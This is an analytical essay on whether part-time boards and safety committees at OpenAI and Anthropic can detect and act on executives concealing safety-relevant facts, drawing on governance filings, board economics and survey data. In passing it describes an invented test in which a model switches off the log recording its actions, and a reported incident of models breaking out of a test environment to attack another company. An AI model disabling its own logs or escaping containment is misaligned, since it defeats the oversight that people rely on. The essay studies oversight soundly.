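# Can part-time boards detect and act on concealment by the executives of AI companies?

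## What boards and safety committees are, and what can be hidden from them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers), have given a formal duty to oversee safety to people who do not work there full time. These part-time overseers include the head of a university department, the chief executive of a drug company and a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The executives they supervise work at the company full time and decide most of what the overseers hear about it. The question is whether the overseers can find out that executives are keeping something from them and act on it in time.

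### Boards, committees, parents and trusts

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, supervises them and can dismiss them, but it does not run the company. The chief executive and other leaders hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors normally answer to stockholders, who elect them, can remove them and can hold them legally accountable. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' returns.

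A committee is a small group of directors whom the full board assigns to one subject, such as pay, audit or safety. It meets separately, goes into more detail than the full board has time for, and reports back. It can decide only what the board has delegated to it.

A nonprofit parent is a separate organisation that controls a company. It has its own board and no owners expecting a return. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the best-known case. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held only 26% of the company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, but it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. All but one of the Foundation's directors at that date also took seats on the company's board, so the parent mainly gives the same people additional duties and adds few new people to oversee the executives.

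Anthropic has a different arrangement, a trust whose trustees hold a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, and that this number was due to rise to a majority over time. Trustees are one step further from the company than directors, because they choose the people who supervise its executives, so news of a bad test result has further to travel to reach them.

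An independent director is, roughly, someone who is not an executive or employee and has no financial, business or family tie that would give them a reason to side with management. Independent directors tend to know less about the company, because the people who know a company best mostly work for it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is an example of this tradeoff. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, the four directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive. By September, Altman had left and the committee was made up of outsiders. His departure removed a member with an obvious stake in the releases under review, but he was also the only one of the four who ran the company day to day.

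Independence also comes in degrees. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) noted that its trustees hold no equity in the company. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. His move shows that a rule about shares still allows other ties, such as a future job, though it implies nothing about how he behaved as a trustee. Stock-exchange rules also leave gaps. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's hold on the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's usual requirement of an independent nominating committee, and the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

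### Who does the job today

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety across the whole group and can hold back a model's release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026.

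Anthropic divides oversight between its board's safety and risk committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As of October 2026, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust, led by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, elects a majority of the board and receives briefings on risk.

Nearly all of these people have another demanding job. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Inside Philanthropy notes that Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, is chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Christiano remains an adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the post is unlikely to give him a second source of information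 about OpenAI's models.

### How a part-time member learns things

Part-time members learn about a company mainly by reading papers that staff prepare before a meeting, watching presentations by management, and asking questions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes much the same arrangement. Company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It also has "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This may be its most useful source, since those people saw the tests, but that depends on details OpenAI did not give, such as who picks the representatives and whether an executive is in the room.

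Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets out the company's process step by step. Staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust only afterwards. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

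Two features of this procedure make deception harder. The overseers see the internal comments, so a dissenting expert's objection should reach them along with the conclusion. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so many people who might know better would see a false statement in it, while far fewer hear a remark in a board meeting. Some parts of the procedure are new, such as regular briefings for the Trust, which became a formal requirement only in April 2026, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

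All three ways of learning share a weakness: management chooses the topics, the wording and the date, and a question helps only if the member knows enough to ask it. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows more than the other. Some asymmetry is normal, because a board hires a chief executive to know the business better than it does. It becomes dangerous when the better-informed party could lose something by sharing, such as a launch date or a job. A second asymmetry exists within the company, because test engineers know things that the chief executive does not.

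Overseers lack two kinds of information. Hard information can be recorded and checked by somebody who was not there, such as a test score, a profit figure or the time stamp on an email. Soft information is judgement and impression, such as whether the head of safety seemed uneasy or whether the chief executive is candid. People who work together every day pick up soft information without trying, while a director who comes in for meetings gets little of it, and what they do get is rehearsed. Hard information is easier to pass on, but demanding it solves less of the problem in frontier AI than it would in banking, because what reaches the board as a test result may rest on somebody's opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its newest model had crossed a danger threshold for the automation of AI research, and that doing so took assessments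 "more subjective than we would like".

### Five ways a fact fails to arrive

In an invented case, a developer is about to release a model. Its testers have run 200 trials to see whether the model will switch off the log that records its actions. The model was able to reach the log in only ten trials, and it switched the log off in six of those. The safety committee will soon meet to review the release. The test result is a material fact, meaning one that could change the committee's decision.

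The most direct way to hide an incident from the committee is to lie about it. For example, a member asks whether the model ever tampered with its log, and the chief executive says no, knowing that it did.

An executive needs less nerve to omit a test than to lie about it. The committee's papers might cover a dozen other tests, and nobody asks about the missing one because nobody on the committee knows it exists.

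Slanted framing misleads using only true statements. For example, executives might show the committee a slide saying that the log stayed intact in 97% of trials (194 out of 200), but not disclose that the model switched the log off in 60% of the trials in which it could.

Executives can hide a result from a committee by reporting it late, even if the report is complete and accurate. For example, they might have the result on Monday, let the committee clear the release on Thursday, and include the result in the next month's papers.

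The fifth version is non-escalation. An engineer attributes the six cases to a fault in the test software, makes a note to look again and moves on to other work. The chief executive never hears of them and tells the committee, in good faith, that testing raised no concerns.

The first four cases are concealment, because someone knew a fact they owed the committee and withheld it. The fifth is non-escalation, because nobody meant to keep the fact from the committee. Board members can't tell the two apart from their papers or the chief executive's manner. Only evidence from lower in the company, about who knew what and when, can separate them. The two need different remedies. Concealment is a reason to doubt the executive, and perhaps to dismiss them. Non-escalation is a reason to repair the reporting line, which sacking an honest chief executive would not fix.

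The distinction is not always clear, because an executive who makes bad news unwelcome may never receive any to hide. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, says that the company's handling of their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute. If it is right, less news from staff would reach the SSC, whether or not anybody at the top wanted that.

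The five also differ in the evidence they leave. A lie leaves a false statement that a document or a witness can contradict, but a careful executive would seldom need to lie to mislead a board. A delay leaves two dates to compare. An omission is visible only to somebody with a list of all the tests. Slanted framing may be the hardest to prove, since the executive can defend every sentence and the committee must argue about emphasis.

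### Five tasks for an overseer

After receiving a signal, an overseer still has to believe it, agree with colleagues about it, act, and make the action last.

The letter from the three dismissed employees is an unusual signal because it went directly to the SSC, among other bodies, rather than through an executive. But receiving it settled little, and Korbak and colleagues themselves acknowledged that several versions of events were going around. A committee member with two conflicting accounts and no independent access to the records can only judge who seems more honest, and that judgment relies on soft information.

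Whether a board agrees to act depends on votes as well as persuasion. In early October 2026, one of the seven seats on Anthropic's board was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts three of the six sitting directors as elected by the Trust. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote about his own candour would presumably be a conflict, but a vote to delay a release might not be.

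To be effective, a board must act before the harm occurs, and its decision must last. Outsiders know little about how often the SSC has acted in time. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within days. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

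Overseers must succeed at all five of these tasks. If they have an 80% chance at each one, given success at the ones before, their chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Even if every signal were certain to get through, making the first task a sure success, the figure would rise only to 41%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the tasks affect each other. A document that proves the point makes it easier for overseers to believe the signal, reach agreement and persist, while a hunch makes all three harder. The quality of the signal therefore matters as well as whether it arrives.

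People who disagree about part-time oversight mostly disagree about whether boards are weaker at detecting concealment or at acting on it. Some think independent members with the power to stop a release are enough, because executives who need a committee's consent have good reason to be honest with it. Others reply that part-time boards know only what executives tell them, so they don't use that power because they don't know when it is needed. Still others think overseers need their own staff, or that the state should do the overseeing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, leaned towards giving overseers staff when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could actually hire staff.

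## The case that independent members with the power to stop a release are enough

A committee that can withhold approval can refuse to clear a model until executives produce enough evidence, so it does not have to discover what they are hiding. Drug approval works in roughly this way. A manufacturer must run trials and hand over the results before it can sell a medicine, and the regulator can wait until it does. On this view, it matters less that part-time overseers know little about the company, because the executives, who know more, need their approval.

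### How a veto draws out information

Economists call the underlying argument unravelling. Suppose a safety test gives a score between 0 (dangerous) and 100 (safe), with every score equally likely. The executives know the score and can prove it, but the committee sees only what they choose to show. If they show nothing, the committee might assume an average score of 50, so executives with a higher score would do better to reveal it. Knowing this, the committee then takes silence to mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, which gives executives with scores between 25 and 50 a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only executives with the worst results stay silent, so the committee can infer from their silence that the results are bad.

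The veto makes silence expensive. A committee that could only advise might have the same suspicions, but the executives could launch anyway.

The argument works only if the committee knows there is a result to ask about. In the invented case of the model that switched off its log, nobody on the committee knew about the test, so the members could infer nothing from the executives' silence. A supporter of the veto can answer that the committee should demand a full list of tests, signed by the head of testing, before every release. To leave out the log test, the head of testing would then have to sign a false list, which is easier to expose than an omission. The requirement would also uncover some results that nobody had escalated, because somebody would have to go through the records before signing.

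Independent members also have different incentives from executives, who gain money and standing from a successful launch. A professor on the safety committee gains almost nothing if a model comes out in March rather than April, but could be remembered for approving one that caused a disaster. Members in that position should lean towards asking for more evidence, and executives who expect the request will prepare the evidence in advance.

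### What OpenAI's committee can do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for a set of commitments. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

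The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain these terms on oversight:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the operating company may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
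- The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
- The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and board committees. The chair receives everything regularly shared with that board, and anything else shared with it about safety and security.
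- The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have a second director, besides the chair, who does not sit on the company's board.

The clause about thresholds is the strongest support for the veto argument because it lets the committee stop a release if it is not satisfied by the evidence. Otherwise, the committee would first have to show that the model had crossed a threshold, and the executives control the evidence for that.

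Access to employees could matter nearly as much. A member who doubts a briefing could ask to speak to the engineer who ran the test, and the company would have trouble refusing, since the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The chair's right to information covers only what executives share with the company's board, so a result they keep from that board doesn't reach the chair either.

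The arrangement is also fairly hard to undo. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the original plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, that stockholders can remove a company director with a two-thirds vote of the shares. But the nonprofit holds 26%, so if it votes against removal, about 90% of the other shares must vote in favor. Stockholders have no vote on who sits on the SSC, because it belongs to the nonprofit.

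When the attorneys general signed off, the committee's four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone (a retired general who had led US Cyber Command) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony). Kolter knew machine learning in depth and Nakasone knew security, so this was a reasonably well-informed group of outsiders.

### What Anthropic's trustees can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main power is to choose directors, and it has no comparable veto. As of early October 2026, by loops' count, the Trust had elected four of the seven directors, common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected one. A board majority can instruct a chief executive to hold back a model, so the Trust could in principle stop a release through the directors it picks. The trustees would first have to learn of the problem, and then persuade those directors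 or replace them. Risk reports need the trustees' approval only when they rely heavily on the risks from competitors' models.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 kept the Trust's majority and gave the founders control of most other matters. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters through a single special share (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that this control ends once their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but stockholders can amend it.

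How easily they can do so matters, because an overseer has less leverage over executives who can abolish it. The Trust's designers explained in 2023, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a change would take a supermajority of stockholders and that the required share would rise over time. The founders' 50.1% is not a supermajority, so they would need other stockholders' votes. Employees could supply those votes if Mowshowitz is right that the two groups together have enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a similar worry before the filing, that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

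However, loops examined the certificate of incorporation in force before the filing and found no clause letting other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any way of dissolving the Trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The trustees also choose their successors, in consultation with Anthropic, so an executive cannot simply vote out a trustee who asks awkward questions.

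The Responsible Scaling Policy entitles the trustees to briefings and risk reports. They can also ask for an outside review of those reports, according to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai. That right could be valuable, but a blog post is weak evidence for it. All of this rests on a voluntary policy that Anthropic wrote and has revised before. The trust agreement may contain firmer rights, but outsiders cannot check. The argument for the veto therefore fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, whose executives can usually release a model without asking the trustees.

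### The record of OpenAI's committee

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien about the committee's past interventions. He had to discuss them on 12 May 2026, when he testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the organisation and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

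The delays over data are the best evidence for this view. The committee delayed the release while it waited for answers, which gave the company a reason to provide them, and it did not need to prove that anybody was hiding anything. The two formal delays also weaken the suspicion that outside directors would never dare to hold up a product worth billions.

But the testimony leaves out almost everything needed to judge how much this achieved. In the passages quoted, Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons for the delays, which could have lasted two days or two months. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for things that were easy to grant. Kolter was also a director giving evidence in a case against his own organisation, so he had some reason to present its oversight favourably. And the committee could request missing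 data only when it noticed that data was missing, so its chair could not testify about gaps that nobody on the committee noticed.

A slowdown in August 2026 is harder to credit to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities after internal tests of the model, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company attributed the decision to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to build and release. Executives may have slowed down because they expected the committee to refuse, which is how a good veto would usually work. But they might equally have done so without a committee, because the framework required it.

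### Paul Christiano and the second director

Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 as its second machine-learning specialist, and he had unusually strong views on AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

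Two months later he went further, saying that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Still, a member who will publicly ask his own company to stop part of its core research is unlikely to approve a release just to avoid conflict. This is good evidence that he is independent, though he is only one member of the committee.

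Christiano also says in his statement that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This complicates the case for leaving the job to the committee, because the SSC's proceedings are confidential and outsiders can verify very little of its work.

Whether his appointment satisfies the term about a second director depends partly on which report is correct. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, which would not satisfy the term. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account is more reliable because the Foundation made the appointment.

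On that account, Christiano meets Delaware's version of the term, which requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who are not on the company's board. OpenAI met the late October 2026 deadline with several weeks to spare. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit) besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano very probably satisfies this too. He would not count if "current" meant someone already serving when OpenAI signed in October 2025, but that reading seems strained. It would have required an existing director to give up a seat on the company's board. Even Not For Private Gain, which was pressing OpenAI to comply shortly before the appointment, took the term to mean any second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

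### Two boards with mostly the same members

A second nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board only slightly reduces the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only such director. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company OpenAI profiles as a customer on its website. D'Angelo's company also sells access to OpenAI's models. These ties complicate the claim that independent members gain little from a launch.

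The overlap between the two boards is a particular problem for detecting concealment. The nonprofit's board exists partly to check the company's board, but people who accept a misleading briefing as directors of the company are unlikely to see through it as directors of the nonprofit. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires anyone on both boards to take annual training on the two sets of duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

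In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Whitmer also presented the case against his own view. Overlapping boards are common in groups of companies. Shared directors already receive the company's board papers, and they can enforce a decision of the nonprofit without persuading a separate group of people. Supporters can add that the rule about the mission removes the usual conflict of duties, because on safety these directors have the same legal duty on both boards.

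The rule addresses concerns about directors' loyalty better than concerns about their information, because it limits the reasons they may act on but doesn't give them a second source of facts. Directors can also disagree about what the rule requires, since one can sincerely believe that launching quickly serves the mission if a less careful competitor would otherwise launch first. Whitmer would have preferred roughly the reverse arrangement, with about two shared directors and the rest separate.

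### What counts as safety and security

Both the SSC's approval right and the rule about the mission apply only to "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published what it thinks those words cover. The contract that creates the approval right is not public, nor is the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Executives who wanted to avoid the committee could classify a matter as commercial and deal with it themselves, so they might not need to hide any facts.

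Whitmer thinks it is at least arguable that the committee decides its own remit. Kolter described that remit broadly to O'Brien, saying it took in "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons to the effects of chatbots on users' mental health. If so, a vague definition helps an assertive committee, though a timid one much less, because executives cannot point to a clause that keeps it out. Publishing the contract would settle most of this with little obvious harm to OpenAI, and the company's failure to do so makes the broad reading harder to rely on.

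### Matters that nobody brings for approval

A veto gives the committee leverage when executives ask for approval, but much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer happens earlier, while the company is training a model, testing it or using it internally. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and attacked another company in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, with no release awaiting approval. The theft of algorithms, which worries Christiano, could also happen before a release.

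The SSC's formal authority extends beyond releases. It oversees safety processes for developing models as well as deploying them, and its approval right covers the company's "actions" on safety and security. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, guessed that the committee could probably block a training run it thought dangerous. But the committee would first have to be told about the run, and in September 2026 OpenAI's written procedures did little to ensure that. Not For Private Gain found that the Preparedness Framework, which does cover internal use, was 17 months old and did not reflect the committee's power to halt a release. A newer framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applied mostly to models released to outsiders.

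Supporters of the veto reasonably reply that developers release models often. A committee that learns in June of an incident in April can refuse to clear July's model until executives explain why they did not report it, and can require prompt notice of the next incident. Executives who expect this have a reason to report incidents early, even when they do not currently need the committee's approval. The threat could work well against delay and omission in ordinary cases. But it is of little use if the harm comes before the next release, and it depends on the committee learning of the incident. Part-time members with no known staff of their own must rely on the executives to tell them, or on an employee willing to bypass the executives.

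## The case that part-time boards know only what executives tell them

The argument for the veto assumes that executives tell a strict committee more than they would tell a lenient one. Economic theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Executives will consider what overseers might do with news before sharing it, so tougher overseers give them more reason to withhold it.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

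*A theory of friendly boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models two jobs that most boards do, advising the chief executive and monitoring them. In the model, monitoring means trying to take control of a decision from the chief executive. The chief executive likes advice because it makes the company more valuable, but doesn't want to lose control, because the project they prefer differs slightly from the one that would be best for shareholders.

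The model has four steps. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive, who knows more than the board about the company's options, then decides whether to share that knowledge. Next, the board decides how hard to monitor. Finally, the board picks the project if its monitoring succeeds, and the chief executive picks it otherwise.

When the chief executive discloses information, the board gives better advice because it can combine that information with its own. But the board also monitors more closely, because an informed board benefits more from control. A board that knows little has good reason to leave the chief executive alone, since it might override a sound plan and choose a worse one.

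In an invented example, a chief executive gains 3 points from the board's good advice and loses 10 whenever the board overrules them. A lenient board overrules the executive 10% of the time if it knows little and 20% if the executive has told it everything. By disclosing, the executive loses an average of 1 point from being overruled more often but gains 3 from the advice, so they disclose. A tough board overrules the executive 20% of the time if it knows little and 60% if it knows everything. With this board, disclosing means an average loss of 4 points for the same gain of 3, so the executive keeps quiet. The tough board therefore overrules the executive 20% of the time, as often as the lenient board does, but with less information.

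Ferreira and Adams conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. Making the board more independent does no harm as long as the chief executive values its advice enough to keep sharing information with it, but past that point the chief executive stops sharing.

This result depends on the same people advising and monitoring the chief executive. Ferreira and Adams also consider systems with two boards, such as Germany's, where a supervisory board monitors the managers. If other people give the advice, the chief executive can confide in them without helping the monitors, and shareholders can make the monitors as tough as they like without making the advice worse. Separation helps less with detection, because the monitors still need a source of information. If the advisers pass on what they hear, the chief executive will learn to be careful with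 them too.

The model proves that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does. Some evidence is consistent with the model. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) cites research by Westphal and Khanna, who found that directors who ask tough questions or push through governance reforms are not invited to informal meetings. Adams (2009) found in a large survey that directors differ in how they see their two roles, so a chief executive may well confide in one director and be guarded with another.

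The model is fairly discouraging when applied to AI safety. A chief executive with a large staff of full-time researchers will rarely need a part-time director's advice on a technical problem, and so gains little by disclosing it. Christiano is an exception because he is an alignment researcher, which gives executives with an ambiguous result an unusually good reason to consult him. But he may also be the member most willing to press for a halt, which would give them an unusually good reason not to.

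In the model, a board that knows little tends to leave the chief executive alone. But the SSC can veto a release, and it can refuse one because it knows too little. The model fits better where executives don't need anyone's approval, which covers much of what happens inside OpenAI between releases and most decisions at Anthropic.

### Gilson and Gordon's diagnosis

Even a chief executive who does not plan to hide anything oversees the flow of information to directors who have little time and little help. In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Gilson and Gordon call the directors of large American companies "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

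Directors have little information because boards typically meet about every two months, and management largely sets the agenda and selects the papers. Their main source of information outside management is the share price, which reflects the work of professional analysts and investors. Directors rely on it heavily, which is reasonable for judging whether management is making money. A safety committee has no similar source. Investors know even less than the committee about whether a model tampers with its logs, so the share price is unlikely to reveal such tampering.

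Directors are under-resourced because they have no easy way to get detailed information about the business except from management. Gilson and Gordon give the example of the bank JPMorgan Chase, whose workforce grew from 9,662 in 1976 to 252,539 in 2017 while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. During those years the bank lost $6.2 billion in the "London Whale" affair, on trades it had presented as a way to reduce risk. Gilson and Gordon think more directors would not have solved the problem, because large boards work badly and extra committees split up the board's knowledge. They would rather give some directors their own analysts.

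Gilson and Gordon use "bounded motivation" to mean that a director's pay hardly depends on how well they do the job, and that most directors are either retired or busy with another full-time post. A public embarrassment could hurt directors more than a success would help them. Gilson and Gordon worry that this makes directors too timid to back a risky business strategy, but accept that it may make them better at checking compliance. Bounded motivation is therefore less of a problem for a safety committee, where caution is welcome. Still, the same fear could discourage a director from looking for trouble that they would then have to deal with.

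### Hours and pages

Recent surveys found that public-company directors spend roughly 240 to 320 hours a year on board work. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours, compared with 148 for directors of private companies. Another Spencer Stuart survey, apparently an earlier one, found 321 and 150 hours, though those figures came from only 95 directors. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reported that independent directors' time had risen from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade. Even 321 hours a year is only about six hours a week, including travel. An executive who works 50 hours a week spends about eight times as long on the company.

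Committee work takes up only part of those hours. The audit committee is the most time-consuming of the three standard committees, yet in the survey with the higher figure, 58% of public-company directors who sat on one spent no more than about six hours a month on its work.

Boards of large American companies have not met more often as their duties have grown. Shapira and colleagues report an average of 7.7 board meetings in 2024, slightly fewer than 20 years earlier. They also found that the total number of board and committee meetings at 24 of the largest companies fell from an average of about 38 in 2015 to 35 in 2023. Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers, found an increase from an average of 23 board and committee meetings in 2019 to 31 in 2025, though it drew on a different set of organisations. Meeting counts are also a poor measure of quality. Nissan's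 board meetings under its former chief Carlos Ghosn lasted an average of 19 minutes, according to an investigation cited in Davis's *Closing the Information Gap* (2019).

*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide from Board Intelligence and the Chartered Governance Institute, puts the average set of board papers at 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019. Reading the full set would take between seven and 20 hours. Directors spend about four, though this figure is anecdotal. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, also by Pantelides, gives an average director's reading speed as 30 pages an hour, so four hours is enough for 120 pages, a little over half the set. For the largest companies in that data, committee papers bring the total to nearly 600 pages a month. A typical meeting at a fairly large company leaves about 21 minutes for each agenda item.

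Board Intelligence makes money by improving board papers, so it has a reason to stress how bad they are. But a survey it ran with the Society for Corporate Governance, whose members prepare such papers, found a similar reading load. Directors can receive 300 to more than 500 pages for board and committee meetings in a short period, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026).

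A long set of board papers can hide a fact without leaving it out. If the result of the log test is on page 170, executives can truthfully say that they disclosed it, but a director who stops at page 120 won't see it. Shapira and colleagues argue that this overload helps managers conceal damaging information. They cite a survey in which 42% of respondents said management was not "up-front enough about bad news" in its briefing notes. That figure is a better measure of suspicion than of concealment, since directors can't report on bad news that never reached them. Executives seem to see room for improvement too. In a survey that the law firm Cooley summarised in *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management*, executives' most common suggestion for how management could help the board was to be more open about risks and challenges, though only 32% chose it.

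Shorter papers would ease the overload, but somebody has to decide what to cut. That is often the company secretary, who organises the board's meetings. Morrison (2026), in *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight*, quotes one as saying, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." In that survey, half of organisations had heard from directors that the papers were too long. But shorter papers also give management more say over what directors see. Executives could more easily justify leaving an awkward result out of a two-page summary of safety testing, although they would find it harder to bury one they included.

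All these averages come from ordinary companies, and the hours worked by members of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety committees are not public. A committee with one subject doesn't have to divide its attention between executive pay, tariffs and climate reports, so it can examine that subject more closely in the same time. But some safety committee members also have general board work. D'Angelo, for instance, sits on the board of OpenAI's operating company.

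### What a reassuring briefing is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that executives are hiding something important from a safety committee, and they give the committee a reassuring briefing. Suppose also that executives with something to hide would give such a briefing 90% of the time, and that executives with nothing to hide would give one 95% of the time rather than always, because they sometimes have bad news to report.

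Suppose there are 1,000 committees in this position, and executives are hiding something from 100 of them. Of those 100 committees, 90 hear a reassuring briefing, as do 855 of the other 900. Executives are therefore hiding something from 90 of the 945 committees that hear a reassuring briefing. The briefing lowers the chance of concealment only from 10% to about 9.5%, because executives who are hiding something give reassuring briefings almost as often as those who are not.

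Now suppose each committee has an independent channel, such as a test engineer it can call without going through management. The channel flags 40% of hidden matters and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where executives are hiding nothing. The table gives the results for the same 1,000 committees, treating the briefing and the channel separately.

| What the committee receives | Executives hiding something | Executives hiding nothing | Chance of concealment |
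|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring briefing | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Worrying briefing | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Flag from the channel | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| No flag from the channel | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |

The channel misses most hidden matters, but the committee learns far more from it than from the briefing. A flag raises the chance of concealment from 10% to about 47%, and silence lowers it to about 6.6%. A flag is informative because it is eight times as likely when executives are hiding something as when they are not (40% against 5%). A reassuring briefing is almost equally likely in both cases (90% against 95%), so it carries almost no information. If the committee heard the reassuring briefing and then received a flag, and the two signals were otherwise unrelated, the chance of concealment would still be about 46%.

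In the example, 45 of the 85 flags are false alarms. A committee that receives a flag has good reason to demand the records, but it would be rash to dismiss a chief executive on that evidence alone.

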